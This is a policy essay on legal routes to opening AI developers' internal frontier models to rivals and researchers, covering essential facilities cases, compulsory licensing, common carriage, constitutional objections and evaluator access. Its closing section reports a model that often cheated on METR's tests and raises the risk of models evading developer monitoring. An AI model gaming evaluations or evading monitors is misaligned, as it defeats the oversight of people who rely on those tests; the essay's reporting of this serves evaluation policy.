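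Contact between rivals also carries an antitrust risk. American and European law forbid competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. Musk's regular calls could move from security flaws to launch dates. If the companies agreed to hold back a model, a customer or regulator might call it collusion, even if their motive was safety. Internal model transparency needs less contact, because researchers would use a rival's API under a legal duty rather than a private agreement. But companies that can see each other's future products may find it easier to avoid competing directly. A statute could reduce the risk by exempting only the access it requires, keeping the researchers who test a rival's model away from sales and pricing, and requiring reviewers to send safety concerns to a regulator as well as to the developer.

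## When competition law can force a company to share

Without a new statute, a company that wanted access to a rival's internal model would have to rely on competition law. Businesses can normally choose whom they supply, but under the essential facilities doctrine, a dominant company may have to give rivals access to something they need and can't reproduce. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023) describes the doctrine as generally recognised, and ties it to section 2 of the US Sherman Act and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). This overstates the doctrine's standing in the United States, where the Supreme Court has never endorsed it by name. No court is known to have applied it to an unreleased AI model.

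### The American cases

The doctrine began with railways. A group of railroads controlled the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains used to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. In the Terminal Railroad case (1912), the Supreme Court required the group to admit competing railroads on reasonable terms. Otter Tail (1973) applied similar reasoning to a single company, an electric utility. The utility had refused to sell electricity to towns that wanted to run their own local power systems, or to carry other suppliers' electricity to them over its lines.

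In MCI v. AT&T (1983), an appeals court set out a test. AT&T had refused to connect MCI, a long-distance competitor, to its local telephone networks. To win such a case, a competitor had to prove four things:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility
- the competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it
- the monopolist has denied the competitor its use
- the monopolist could feasibly provide it

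In Aspen Skiing (1985), the defendant owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. It ended a joint ticket it had long sold with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had apparently given up sales to hurt a competitor. The Court avoided the language of essential facilities, and *ICANN and Antitrust* objects that it therefore never examined how important the joint ticket was to competition.

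The Court took a narrower view of the duty to share in Verizon v. Trinko (2004). A law firm that was an AT&T telephone customer sued Verizon for not giving competitors the network access that a 1996 statute required. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, placed Aspen Skiing near the outer limit of liability, and declined to recognise or repudiate the essential facilities doctrine. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, require judges to set prices and terms, and help competitors collude.

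The Court's distinction between the two cases matters most for an internal model. Aspen Skiing already sold lift tickets to the public, while the network components that Verizon's competitors wanted existed only inside the company, which offered them to rivals only because the statute required it. A model that its developer uses only internally is much more like Verizon's components than Aspen's tickets.

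### The European cases

In Magill (1995), the EU's Court of Justice upheld an order that broadcasters license their programme listings, which they had refused to a publisher that wanted to print a complete weekly television guide. The court was stricter in Bronner (1998), when a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Paul, Weiss' *ECJ Hands Down Landmark Decision on Access Restriction Abuses* lists the resulting conditions. The input must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition in the market that depends on it, and the refusal must have no objective justification. The Austrian publisher could sell papers through shops or the post, so the network was not indispensable.

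IMS Health (2004), a case about a format for organising German drug-sales data, confirmed a further condition for forcing a company to share intellectual property, that its refusal must block a new product. Regulators fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 for withholding data from rivals and for tying its media player to Windows, according to teiss' *Google loses fight on Android Auto access*. An EU court upheld the decision in 2007, reading the earlier conditions more loosely.

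The judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, went further. Google refused to make the system work with JuicePass, an app for finding charging stations, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), such a refusal can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform. Access need only make the app more attractive, provided the company didn't build the platform "solely for the needs of its own business" but meant other companies to use it.

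The guidelines that the European Commission adopted on 3 September 2026 keep this division. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* notes that the indispensability test still applies when a company refuses to supply something it developed only for itself. The guidelines assess restrictions on other inputs more broadly.

### Whether any developer is dominant

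Under the same guidelines, a market share of 50% or more held over time can by itself be evidence of dominance, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission*. American courts usually look for a larger share.

An unreleased model has no customers and therefore no market share. A case could still be possible in Europe, because in IMS Health the Court of Justice accepted a hypothetical market for an input that its owner didn't sell separately. A regulator could treat models that speed up AI research as the input, and the next generation of commercial models as the market that depends on it. The regulator would still have to show that one company controls the input. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build frontier models, and a lead of a few months on some tests doesn't by itself establish dominance.

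Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, with more competition behind the frontier. They think the essential facilities doctrine might apply where such models become platforms for other businesses. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or oligopolistic. But if three companies each held a third of the market, all would be below the Commission's 40% guide for dominance. A regulator could try to prove that they were collectively dominant, but this would be difficult while they were visibly competing with one another.

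Section 19a of Germany's competition act offers a way around this problem because it applies to companies of "paramount significance" across markets, without requiring dominance in any one of them. But Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, doubts that the section's fixed list of forbidden conduct would cover a refusal to provide access to a model.

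### Whether rivals can duplicate the model

A frontier model rarely stays ahead for a year, whereas a bridge over the Mississippi can remain the only practical crossing for decades. ChinaTalk estimates that even Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind. If a well-funded rival can build an equivalent model within a year, a judge will probably conclude that it can duplicate the facility. Under Bronner, a claimant also can't rely on its own small size. It has to show that a second facility would be uneconomic even for a company as large as the owner. A start-up that could never afford to train a frontier model would therefore lose its claim if Google could afford to train one.

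The claimant's best reply is that if each internal model helps its developer build a better one within three months, a rival could eventually reproduce any given model but would never catch up. To accept this argument, a court would have to treat a whole series of models as one facility. It would also need good evidence that AI is accelerating AI research by that much, and none of the classic cases required anything similar to either step.

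*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) suggests that claims against AI companies under the essential facilities doctrine are unlikely to succeed, since it is "very hard to show that a facility is essential." It cites an unsuccessful attempt to use the doctrine in a dispute over scraping data from websites. An unreleased frontier model is harder to replace than most website data, but other developers' models are still substitutes for it in many uses.

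### Whether a purely internal tool escapes

A model that a company builds only for its own staff falls outside the reasoning in Android Auto, so the stricter Bronner conditions apply. It is hard to decide which models fit that description. According to Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, the Court treats open platforms differently partly because the owner has paid for the platform expecting others to use it and has already given some of them access. He is a lawyer for the Commission, giving his personal views, and he suggests that the distinction depends on the company's purpose when it decides to develop the platform.

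Four models from 2026 show how much could depend on that purpose. The last column is a prediction, because no court has ruled on any of these models.

| Model | Access for outsiders | Likely EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model 2 | None, and no plans for release | Bronner, unless Anthropic originally built it for sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None, after OpenAI cancelled an October launch | Disputed, since OpenAI had intended to sell it |
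| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, for cybersecurity | Disputed, since some outsiders had access |
| Claude Fable 5 | General sale | Android Auto |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest of these cases. OpenAI planned to offer it to customers, which satisfies the Court's first reason but not its second. A regulator might look for launch plans and price lists to prove what the company intended, but a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could stop writing them.

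A regulator could also argue that the relevant platform is the API, not the model. Developers built their APIs for outside customers, so withholding the newest model would restrict a platform that is already open. The argument has some support in Android Auto, where Google had opened its system to media and messaging apps but not to apps like JuicePass. But Enel, the company behind JuicePass, wanted to connect its own product to Google's existing system. A rival AI developer would be asking for a new product that nobody outside the company had used, and a duty to supply it on those grounds might also require any company with an online shop to sell its prototypes.

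The distinction gives developers a reason to keep a model completely secret. Every partner that gets access weakens the claim that the model is for internal use only, and under Aspen Skiing, ending cooperation is legally riskier than never starting it. Crofts (2025), in *Google loss strengthens EU's hand in tackling dominant platforms*, mentions fears that the judgment would discourage open platforms. That effect would hinder wider access to AI models.

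### Whether sharing is feasible

Staff already use internal models over a network, so giving a rival's researchers an API would be technically simple if the developer had enough computing capacity. The main dispute would be over security. Under the Android Auto judgment, a dominant company can refuse access if it produces evidence that access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it gets a reasonable period to do the necessary work and can charge an appropriate fee.

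The danger that a rival's employee might use a model to design a weapon is different, because it threatens the public rather than the platform. A court might not let the developer decide whether that danger justifies refusing access. In Hilti (1991), a case about nail guns, a dominant company claimed that it had to exclude competitors' nails for safety reasons. A European court rejected the claim because public authorities were responsible for dealing with unsafe products. A developer would be in a stronger position if a safety regulator had restricted the model.

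Zapata Sevilla discusses a test that would relax the indispensability requirement and concentrate on whether the refusal to share is justified. As in Aspen Skiing, judges could ask whether the company gave up short-term profits to harm competitors. That test is hard to apply to a model kept for research, because the developer gives up sales but gets faster research in return, which a court could regard as an ordinary business reason.

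### What regulators were pursuing in 2026

The closest current case concerns WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, adopted a policy in October 2025 that barred rival AI assistants from the interface businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. Meta later readmitted them for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission announced that it had ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, pending a final decision (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta objected that the order gave large AI companies a paid service for free, and planned to appeal, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Forced To Drop WhatsApp Fees On AI Chatbot Rivals*.

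The Commission described the interface as infrastructure that Meta had built for others and had previously opened to them. That description fits Android Auto, but it would not fit a model that only staff have used. Klotz and Rama, in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?*, still expect the final case to depend on whether access is indispensable. If they are right, rivals may have to meet that stricter test even for a platform that was once open.

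Other inquiries are less relevant to this problem. Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026) describes a reported US investigation of the chip designer Arm and a Justice Department iniquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Both concern control over chips or the distribution of AI models. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports on a private lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs object that developers cooperate too much, which is the opposite of the complaint a company would make in an essential facilities claim.

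### Investment, delay and price

The usual objection to forced sharing is that companies won't build products they will have to share. Zapata Sevilla favours a strict standard for this reason. He points out that large technology companies also lose money on failures such as Windows Phone, so profits from a successful product don't prove that they can afford to share it. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, is also sceptical of early intervention. He argues that partnerships between technology platforms and AI developers probably reflect an efficient division of labour.

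The objection that forced sharing discourages investment is stronger for an internal research model than for one on sale, because the developer's main return on an internal model comes from being the only one to use it. Payment from rivals could replace some of that return. A court applying competition law would treat lower investment as a harm, whereas the proposal for internal model transparency treats lower investment in coding models as a benefit, because its aim is to slow the race.

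Delay is a more serious practical problem. Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, the Italian authority fined Google in 2021, and the Court of Justice answered the legal questions only in February 2025. The Commission fined Google over its Android contracts in 2018, and SCL's *CJEU upholds Google's €4.1 billion fine in competition law case* reports that the last appeal ended eight years later.

Interim orders are faster, but still too slow. The Commission issued its Meta order 237 days after the company introduced its policy. With the same delay after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, an order would have arrived on 30 November, nearly six months after Fable 5 went on sale. The Meta remedy was also unusually simple. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*, Meta only had to restore its earlier arrangement,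 which required no new technical solution.

That earlier arrangement also supplied a price, which was zero, and Aspen's lift tickets had a retail price. An unreleased model has no price, usage limits or standard contract, so judges would have to invent all of these and revise them with each new version. In Trinko, the Supreme Court said judges are badly suited to this role. The Court of Justice is more willing to require access for an appropriate payment, but it leaves others to set the amount.

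A legislature could create a statutory duty to supply and have a regulator enforce it, but this would affect antitrust claims differently in the US and the EU. In Trinko, the existence of a regulator with power to require sharing counted against an antitrust claim. In the EU, Zapata Sevilla explains, the strict conditions no longer apply once a law requires access, because of the Slovak Telekom judgment (2021). An American access statute should therefore state whether rivals can still sue under antitrust law, while a European one could make such lawsuits easier even without mentioning them.

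## Compulsory licensing and common carriage as models

A legislature that wants to create a duty to supply has two old legal regimes to copy. Under compulsory licensing, the state lets someone use protected technology, usually a patented invention, without the owner's consent and for a set payment. Under common carriage, a business such as a railway must serve everyone who asks, on fair terms. Compulsory licensing has better evidence behind it, but common carriage is closer to what outsiders need from a frontier model because it guarantees a continuing service. Neither would open up a model that its developer uses only internally unless the legislature added further provisions.

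### The Bell System decree

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, made the equipment and owned the research laboratory Bell Labs. The government wanted to split off the manufacturer, Western Electric. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against this, and in 1956 the government settled for less. In a consent decree, Bell agreed to license its existing patents free of charge and its later ones for reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

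*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, but between 1955 and 1960 other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than the comparison predicted. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by only 6%. Four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell showed no increase, so growing interest in Bell's fields is unlikely to explain the rise.

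The total was modest, about 940 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues valued the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, but this assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without the decree.

Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, although 42% of the opened patents were in that field. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other makers, so a competitor could use Bell's patents for free and still have nobody to sell to. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. But Watzinger and Schnitzer found that telecommunications patenting by US inventors rose by 19% after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984,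 with companies unrelated to Bell driving the increase.

If AI follows the same pattern, guaranteed access to models would help a drug-discovery start-up more than a maker of coding tools, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools themselves. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can buy any tool they like, whereas Bell also controlled the customers. But an AI developer can still favour its own product through price, speed or early access.

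The decree didn't noticeably discourage Bell's own research. Bell built on its own patents slightly less often, but total citations still rose. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because Bell was a regulated monopoly that could earn a set return on its investment and had little reason to cut research. Watzinger and colleagues say they would be surprised if such a small response were normal.

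Bell reacted to the cut-off date. By the first half of 1955 it apparently knew that the free licences would cover only patents published before the decree, and its pending applications started taking longer to reach publication. An AI developer would have a similar reason to delay if a law covered only models finished by a certain date.

Bell's licensing of the transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, suggests that licence terms and teaching can matter more than price. Bell began licensing it on standard terms in 1952, during the lawsuit. It held a nine-day symposium, including a factory visit, for 40 companies, and 30 of them then paid $25,000 each in advance for a licence. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 52% from 1953, and didn't rise much further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. The 52% estimate is unreliable because hardly any other patents were comparable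 to the transistor's.

### Powers to force a licence

Bell accepted its licensing duty in a settlement, but governments also have standing powers to override patents. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the US federal government can use a patented invention, or have a contractor use it on its behalf. The patent owner can sue for compensation but can't stop the use. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer lowered its price.

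The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the agency that paid can "march in" and require the owner to license them to others. No agency did so in the Act's first 40 years.

Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, limits how governments can use compulsory licensing. A licence must be non-exclusive, last only as long as its purpose requires and mainly supply the domestic market. The government must normally try to negotiate with the owner first, but it can skip this step in an emergency or to correct anticompetitive conduct.

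The EU's crisis licensing regulation is the newest of these tools, in force since 19 January 2026 according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. It lets the EU grant one licence valid across its member states.

| Power | When a government can use it | What the owner receives | Obstacle for an internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Any time, for federal use | Compensation, set by a court if necessary | Covers patents and copyrights but not trade secrets |
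| Bayh-Dole march-in | When the owner isn't developing the invention, or health or safety needs go unmet, among other grounds | Reasonable terms | Covers only inventions made with federal research money |
| TRIPS Article 31 | Usually after negotiations fail | Adequate payment | Limits patent licences and doesn't create a duty to supply |
| EU crisis licence | As a last resort, in listed types of crisis | Fair and adequate payment | Excludes chips and any duty to disclose trade secrets |

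The EU exclusions come from an official statement on the May 2025 deal, which Press Club Brussels republished. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill*, called the text a win for pharmaceutical companies such as Pfizer and Moderna because it explicitly rules out any obligation to disclose know-how, even in an emergency. ECTA (2025), an association of trade mark and design specialists, still sees an open question. Article 13 forbids patent owners to undermine the licensing process, and a licensee who can't use a patent without the owner's know-how might argue that withholding it undermines that process. The argument would probably fail because of the explicit exclusion.

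### Why a patent licence wouldn't open a model

A patent licence is essentially a promise not to sue. That can be enough for a patented machine, because the patent office has already published a description of how it works. But a developer keeps outsiders away from an internal model by holding the weights on its own servers and keeping secret how it made them, not by threatening to sue. A compulsory licence would therefore leave the model just as inaccessible.

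Bell's licensees needed technical assistance as well as permission to use the patents. Foreign companies could use the patents for free but got no such assistance, and the decree affected them less than it affected other companies. A frontier model depends even more on unpublished knowledge, because its training methods, data and software are mostly trade secrets. TRIPS requires governments to protect trade secrets, and its section on them has no equivalent of Article 31.

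A law could go further and order the developer to hand over the weights. But a licence is supposed to end when its purpose does, and a government can't reliably get the weights back from a company that may have copied them. The licensee would also need enough chips to run the model, and small companies, which gained most from the Bell decree, are the least likely to have them.

If the developer runs the model instead, every request uses its computing power. Bell could license a patent for free because a hundred factories could use it at once at no cost to Bell. If a frontier API were free, the developer would lose money on each request, and a few heavy users could crowd out everyone else. The law would therefore need to regulate the price, speed and capacity of a continuing service, as common carriage does.

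### From railways to broadband

English courts held that innkeepers, ferrymen and others who offered their services to the public had a duty to serve all comers. Congress applied this duty to American railways in 1887, requiring reasonable charges and forbidding undue preference for particular customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let regulators set maximum rates and barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Congress extended common carriage to telephone companies in 1910 and transferred their regulation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934.

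The Telecommunications Act of 1996 went further to help competitors by requiring established local telephone companies to connect rivals to their networks and lease them parts of those networks at cost-based prices. It also let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. The FCC based the lease prices on what an efficient modern network would cost rather than on what the companies had spent. The Supreme Court did not approve this method until 2002, and in 2004 an appeals court struck down important parts of the list of what companies had to lease. A similar dispute over a frontier model would last much longer than the model stayed at the frontier.

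Under US communications law, common-carrier duties apply to a "telecommunications service" but not to an "information service", so broadband providers' duties depend on which of these statutory terms covers internet access. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* describes how successive administrations reversed the classification. In 2015 the FCC classified internet access as a telecommunications service and imposed net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It repealed those rules under the first Trump administration and reinstated them in April 2024.

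In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. It held that broadband companies offer only an information service, so the FCC cannot impose such duties on them without a new law from Congress, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Courts had upheld the FCC's earlier reversals by deferring to its reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws remain in effect.

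The FCC would have even more trouble treating an AI developer as a common carrier. The statute defines an information service as a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information over telecommunications, which describes an AI API fairly well. A legislature that wants common carriage for frontier models should name them and their main duties in the statute. Otherwise each new administration could reverse the agency's rule, or a court could decide that the agency never had the power to make it.

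### Utility rules for AI

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argues for extending rules of this kind to AI. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a few companies control the chips, cloud computing and models on which other businesses depend. Such a company can overcharge those businesses, copy their products or favour its own. An antitrust case usually comes after the damage, and by then the company may have enough economic and political power to resist regulation. They therefore want rules in place beforehand. They answer the objection that AI changes too quickly by arguing that the structure of the industry is fairly stable, even though its products change fast.

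They consider structural separation easier to enforce than non-discrimination. Separation keeps a company out of businesses that depend on its platform, as the Hepburn Act did with railways. Their main AI example is separating cloud computing from models and applications. A company breaks such a rule by entering the forbidden business. To enforce non-discrimination, a regulator has to monitor everyday conduct or wait for complaints from customers, who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

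But a separated platform can still refuse customers or charge them too much. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with equal access and equal prices where a company is dominant, and in some cases let regulators set the rates. They would extend non-discrimination rules to foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) and their APIs. In a footnote, they accept that regulation can also create barriers for new companies.

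The Bell evidence supports their view that access works better when the owner's other businesses are also limited. But separation would do little about internal research. A developer that uses its best model to build the next one is still in the same business, so a rule separating models from applications would not restrict that use. Their proposal for APIs is also meant to help companies that build applications, and these companies mostly need fair terms for models already on sale.

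### A non-discrimination clause

A short clause for a frontier API could run as follows.

A provider that sells access to a frontier model must publish its prices and terms and serve every customer who meets them. Customers who buy the same class of service get the same model version, price, speed and usage limits. The provider's own products count as customers. If capacity runs short, the provider must cut all customers' use by the same percentage, measured against their use in the previous month. It may refuse or suspend a customer only under a published safety rule, an export control or a court order, and never because the customer competes with it. It must give reasons within two working days, and the regulator must decide any appeal within ten.

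Scarce computing power is the first difficulty. Suppose the provider's own coding tool used 60 units of computing power last month and outside customers used 90. The provider then moves some chips to training, leaving 100 units. Under the clause, everyone loses a third, so the coding tool gets 40 units and outside customers get 60. If the clause instead divided capacity by what each customer requested, the provider could claim that its tool needed 180 units, and outside customers would get only 33.

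Past use is a better basis for allocation than requests, but it leaves nothing for a start-up that wasn't already a customer. The regulator could reserve a small share for newcomers. The clause also doesn't stop the provider from moving the chips to training. Counting the company's own research as another customer would prevent that, but the regulator would then decide how much research the company could do.

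Railways had a similar problem with coal cars. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order that required a railway to count the cars carrying its own fuel when it divided scarce cars among mines. Regulators could count those cars in a rail yard, but they would find it harder to check how a developer divides its computing power. The clause would therefore have to require developers to keep usage records and show them to inspectors.

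Dangerous users are a different problem, because a provider can't wait for an appeal before it stops someone from designing a weapon. Common carriers have always been able to refuse some dangerous goods and passengers. The clause allows immediate suspension, but many of the suspended customers would be harmless. Suppose 100 of a million customers are dangerous, and monitoring catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless customer in a thousand. The provider would suspend about 1,000 harmless customers along with the 90 dangerous ones. A fast appeal therefore matters even if the provider is honest.

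A dishonest provider could use a safety rule as a pretext for excluding competitors. The ban on excluding competitors helps only if the regulator can investigate whether the stated reason is genuine, for example by checking whether the provider lets its own staff do the same work. The provider should also be able to give the regulator some details in confidence, because disclosing them more widely could help attackers avoid detection.

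The clause applies only to a provider that "sells access", so it does not cover a model that the developer never offers to anyone. This limit goes back to the origins of common carriage, when a company that carried only its own goods was a private carrier and had no duty to serve strangers. The clause might even encourage secrecy, since a developer could avoid all duties under it by not selling the model. It would also make limited release difficult, because the first sale to a selected partner would oblige the provider to serve everyone. A short exemption for supervised trials would solve that problem.

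To cover internal models, a drafter could add that a model counts as on sale once the developer's staff have used it for 90 days. That would turn the clause into a cap on internal-only use, with the same disputes over when the 90 days begin and what happens if the model isn't safe to release. The clause would also be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

### The takings objection

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had a possible claim over data it had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality, but not over data it submitted later, knowing that the law allowed the government to use and disclose them. By the same reasoning, an access law would be safer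 from such claims if it applied only to models that developers begin training after it passes. A court might still distinguish the two cases, because Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily in return for permission to sell its products.

Rules that force owners to admit outsiders are harder to defend. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court treated a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year as a taking, without asking how much money the farms had lost. The Court distinguished farms from businesses that are already open to the public. That distinction would help defend an access rule for an API on general sale, but a developer could argue that its internal model is more like a farm. The government could reply that sending requests to a server isn't physical entry onto land. The Supreme Court has not decided how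 Cedar Point applies to an AI model.

An older case, Michigan Public Utilities Commission v. Duke (1925), is closer to the 90-day addition. It involved a haulier that carried car bodies under contract for a single manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that a state could not turn such a private carrier into a common carrier simply by passing a law, because that would take its property without compensation. The Court has since become much more tolerant of economic regulation, so the case may carry less weight than its wording suggests, but it is still an obvious precedent for developers to cite.

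Regulating the price of a model already on sale carries less legal risk. Courts have long allowed price controls on utilities as long as the company can earn a reasonable return. A frontier developer would argue that the return should also cover its failed training runs and the risk that a competitor will overtake it within months.

Paying the developer answers the takings objection in principle, because the Constitution requires compensation for a taking but doesn't forbid it. The federal government already uses patents on this basis under section 1498. But compensation could be enormous, because courts normally award the property's market value, and a buyer might pay billions for sole use of a model that speeds up AI research. A limited right to API access would probably cost much less than a transfer of the weights, since the developer could keep using the model and charge for each request.

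### The free-speech objection

Developers could also argue that a duty to serve violates the First Amendment. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Developers choose what their models will discuss and train them to answer in a particular way, so they might claim the same protection for the models' answers and object to producing them for customers they would rather refuse.

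Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are the developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if the output is speech, the government could cite Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities unless military recruiters got the same access as other employers. The law regulated what law schools had to do and left them free to criticise the military. An appeals court also rejected a free-speech challenge to the 2015 net neutrality rules. But AI developers have a better argument than internet providers because they shape the content of each answer rather than only transmitting it.

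The clause regulates who gets access and on what terms. The provider can still decide which subjects its model refuses, as long as it publishes its safety rules and applies them equally. A law would be much harder to defend if it required the model to answer particular questions or present particular opinions, or if it let officials decide which safety rules were politically acceptable.

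## How to give outside researchers and evaluators access

A law that opened internal models only to researchers would require less of a developer than common carriage, because the developer wouldn't have to serve every customer who can pay. The largest version of this idea comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2040. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he proposed that each company give at least ten thousand outside researchers API access to every model it still uses internally. The researchers would do alignment research and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and the company would monitor them heavily.

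### Why Kokotajlo gave up on secrecy

Kokotajlo expected that a developer that built AGI (which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) would keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. A few dozen employees would have to judge whether those systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the employees' warnings to take seriously.

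He had once thought secrecy was safer because openness would intensify the race, and the winner might be a company that cut corners on safety or used its AI to seize power. By 2025 he believed rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out even if the American public didn't, much as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had come to take concentration of power more seriously, too. He had earlier hoped good people would build AGI first, but he now thought even they would be tempted to abuse it.

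He proposes a compromise that would let scientists test the models but keep the weights from terrorists. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models, though he doesn't show how he got that range. He is also less sure of his policies than of his diagnosis. The argument about spying is weaker when applied to American competitors, which probably can't spy on each other as well as a foreign state can and so would learn more from openness.

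### Studying a model and working with it

The case for access parity posted on LessWrong in July 2026 concerns far fewer people. Its reasoning is that much of the important safety work will happen outside the developers, and the people doing it will fall behind if only the developers' staff have the best AI to help them. It leaves open whether giving access to three to five organisations would bring most of the benefit, or whether including a long list would be worthwhile.

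Outsiders need different access to study a model than to use it for other work. Kokotajlo mainly wants them to study the models, for example by testing whether a model deceives its monitors. The case for parity is mainly about using the models, such as having one write software for an unrelated safety project.

| | To study the model | To use it for one's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A version that doesn't refuse, to show what the model can do | Fewer refusals in the researcher's field |
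| Fine-tuning | Needed for many experiments | Rarely needed if the model is already good at research |
| Internals | Needed to examine how the model reaches its answers | Not needed |
| Computing budget | Enough for the planned tests | About as much per person as staff have |

An access law that mentions only "the model" could fail outside researchers and evaluators, because a developer could comply by giving them only a restricted version. In July 2026, Apollo Research had no access to a version of Claude Fable without its restrictions on AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both had schemes that relaxed cyber safeguards for approved organisations, but neither was known to have one for AI research.

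### What evaluators get now

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a general access rule. Developers who sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

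OpenAI gave METR fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it in June 2026. According to METR (2026), this included API access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning). The result was still unclear because the model often cheated on the tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. It also warned that this kind of test can't show whether future models are merely learning to evade the developer's monitoring. Finding that out would require deep access to internal systems.

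OpenAI also had to approve METR's report. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this.

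Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

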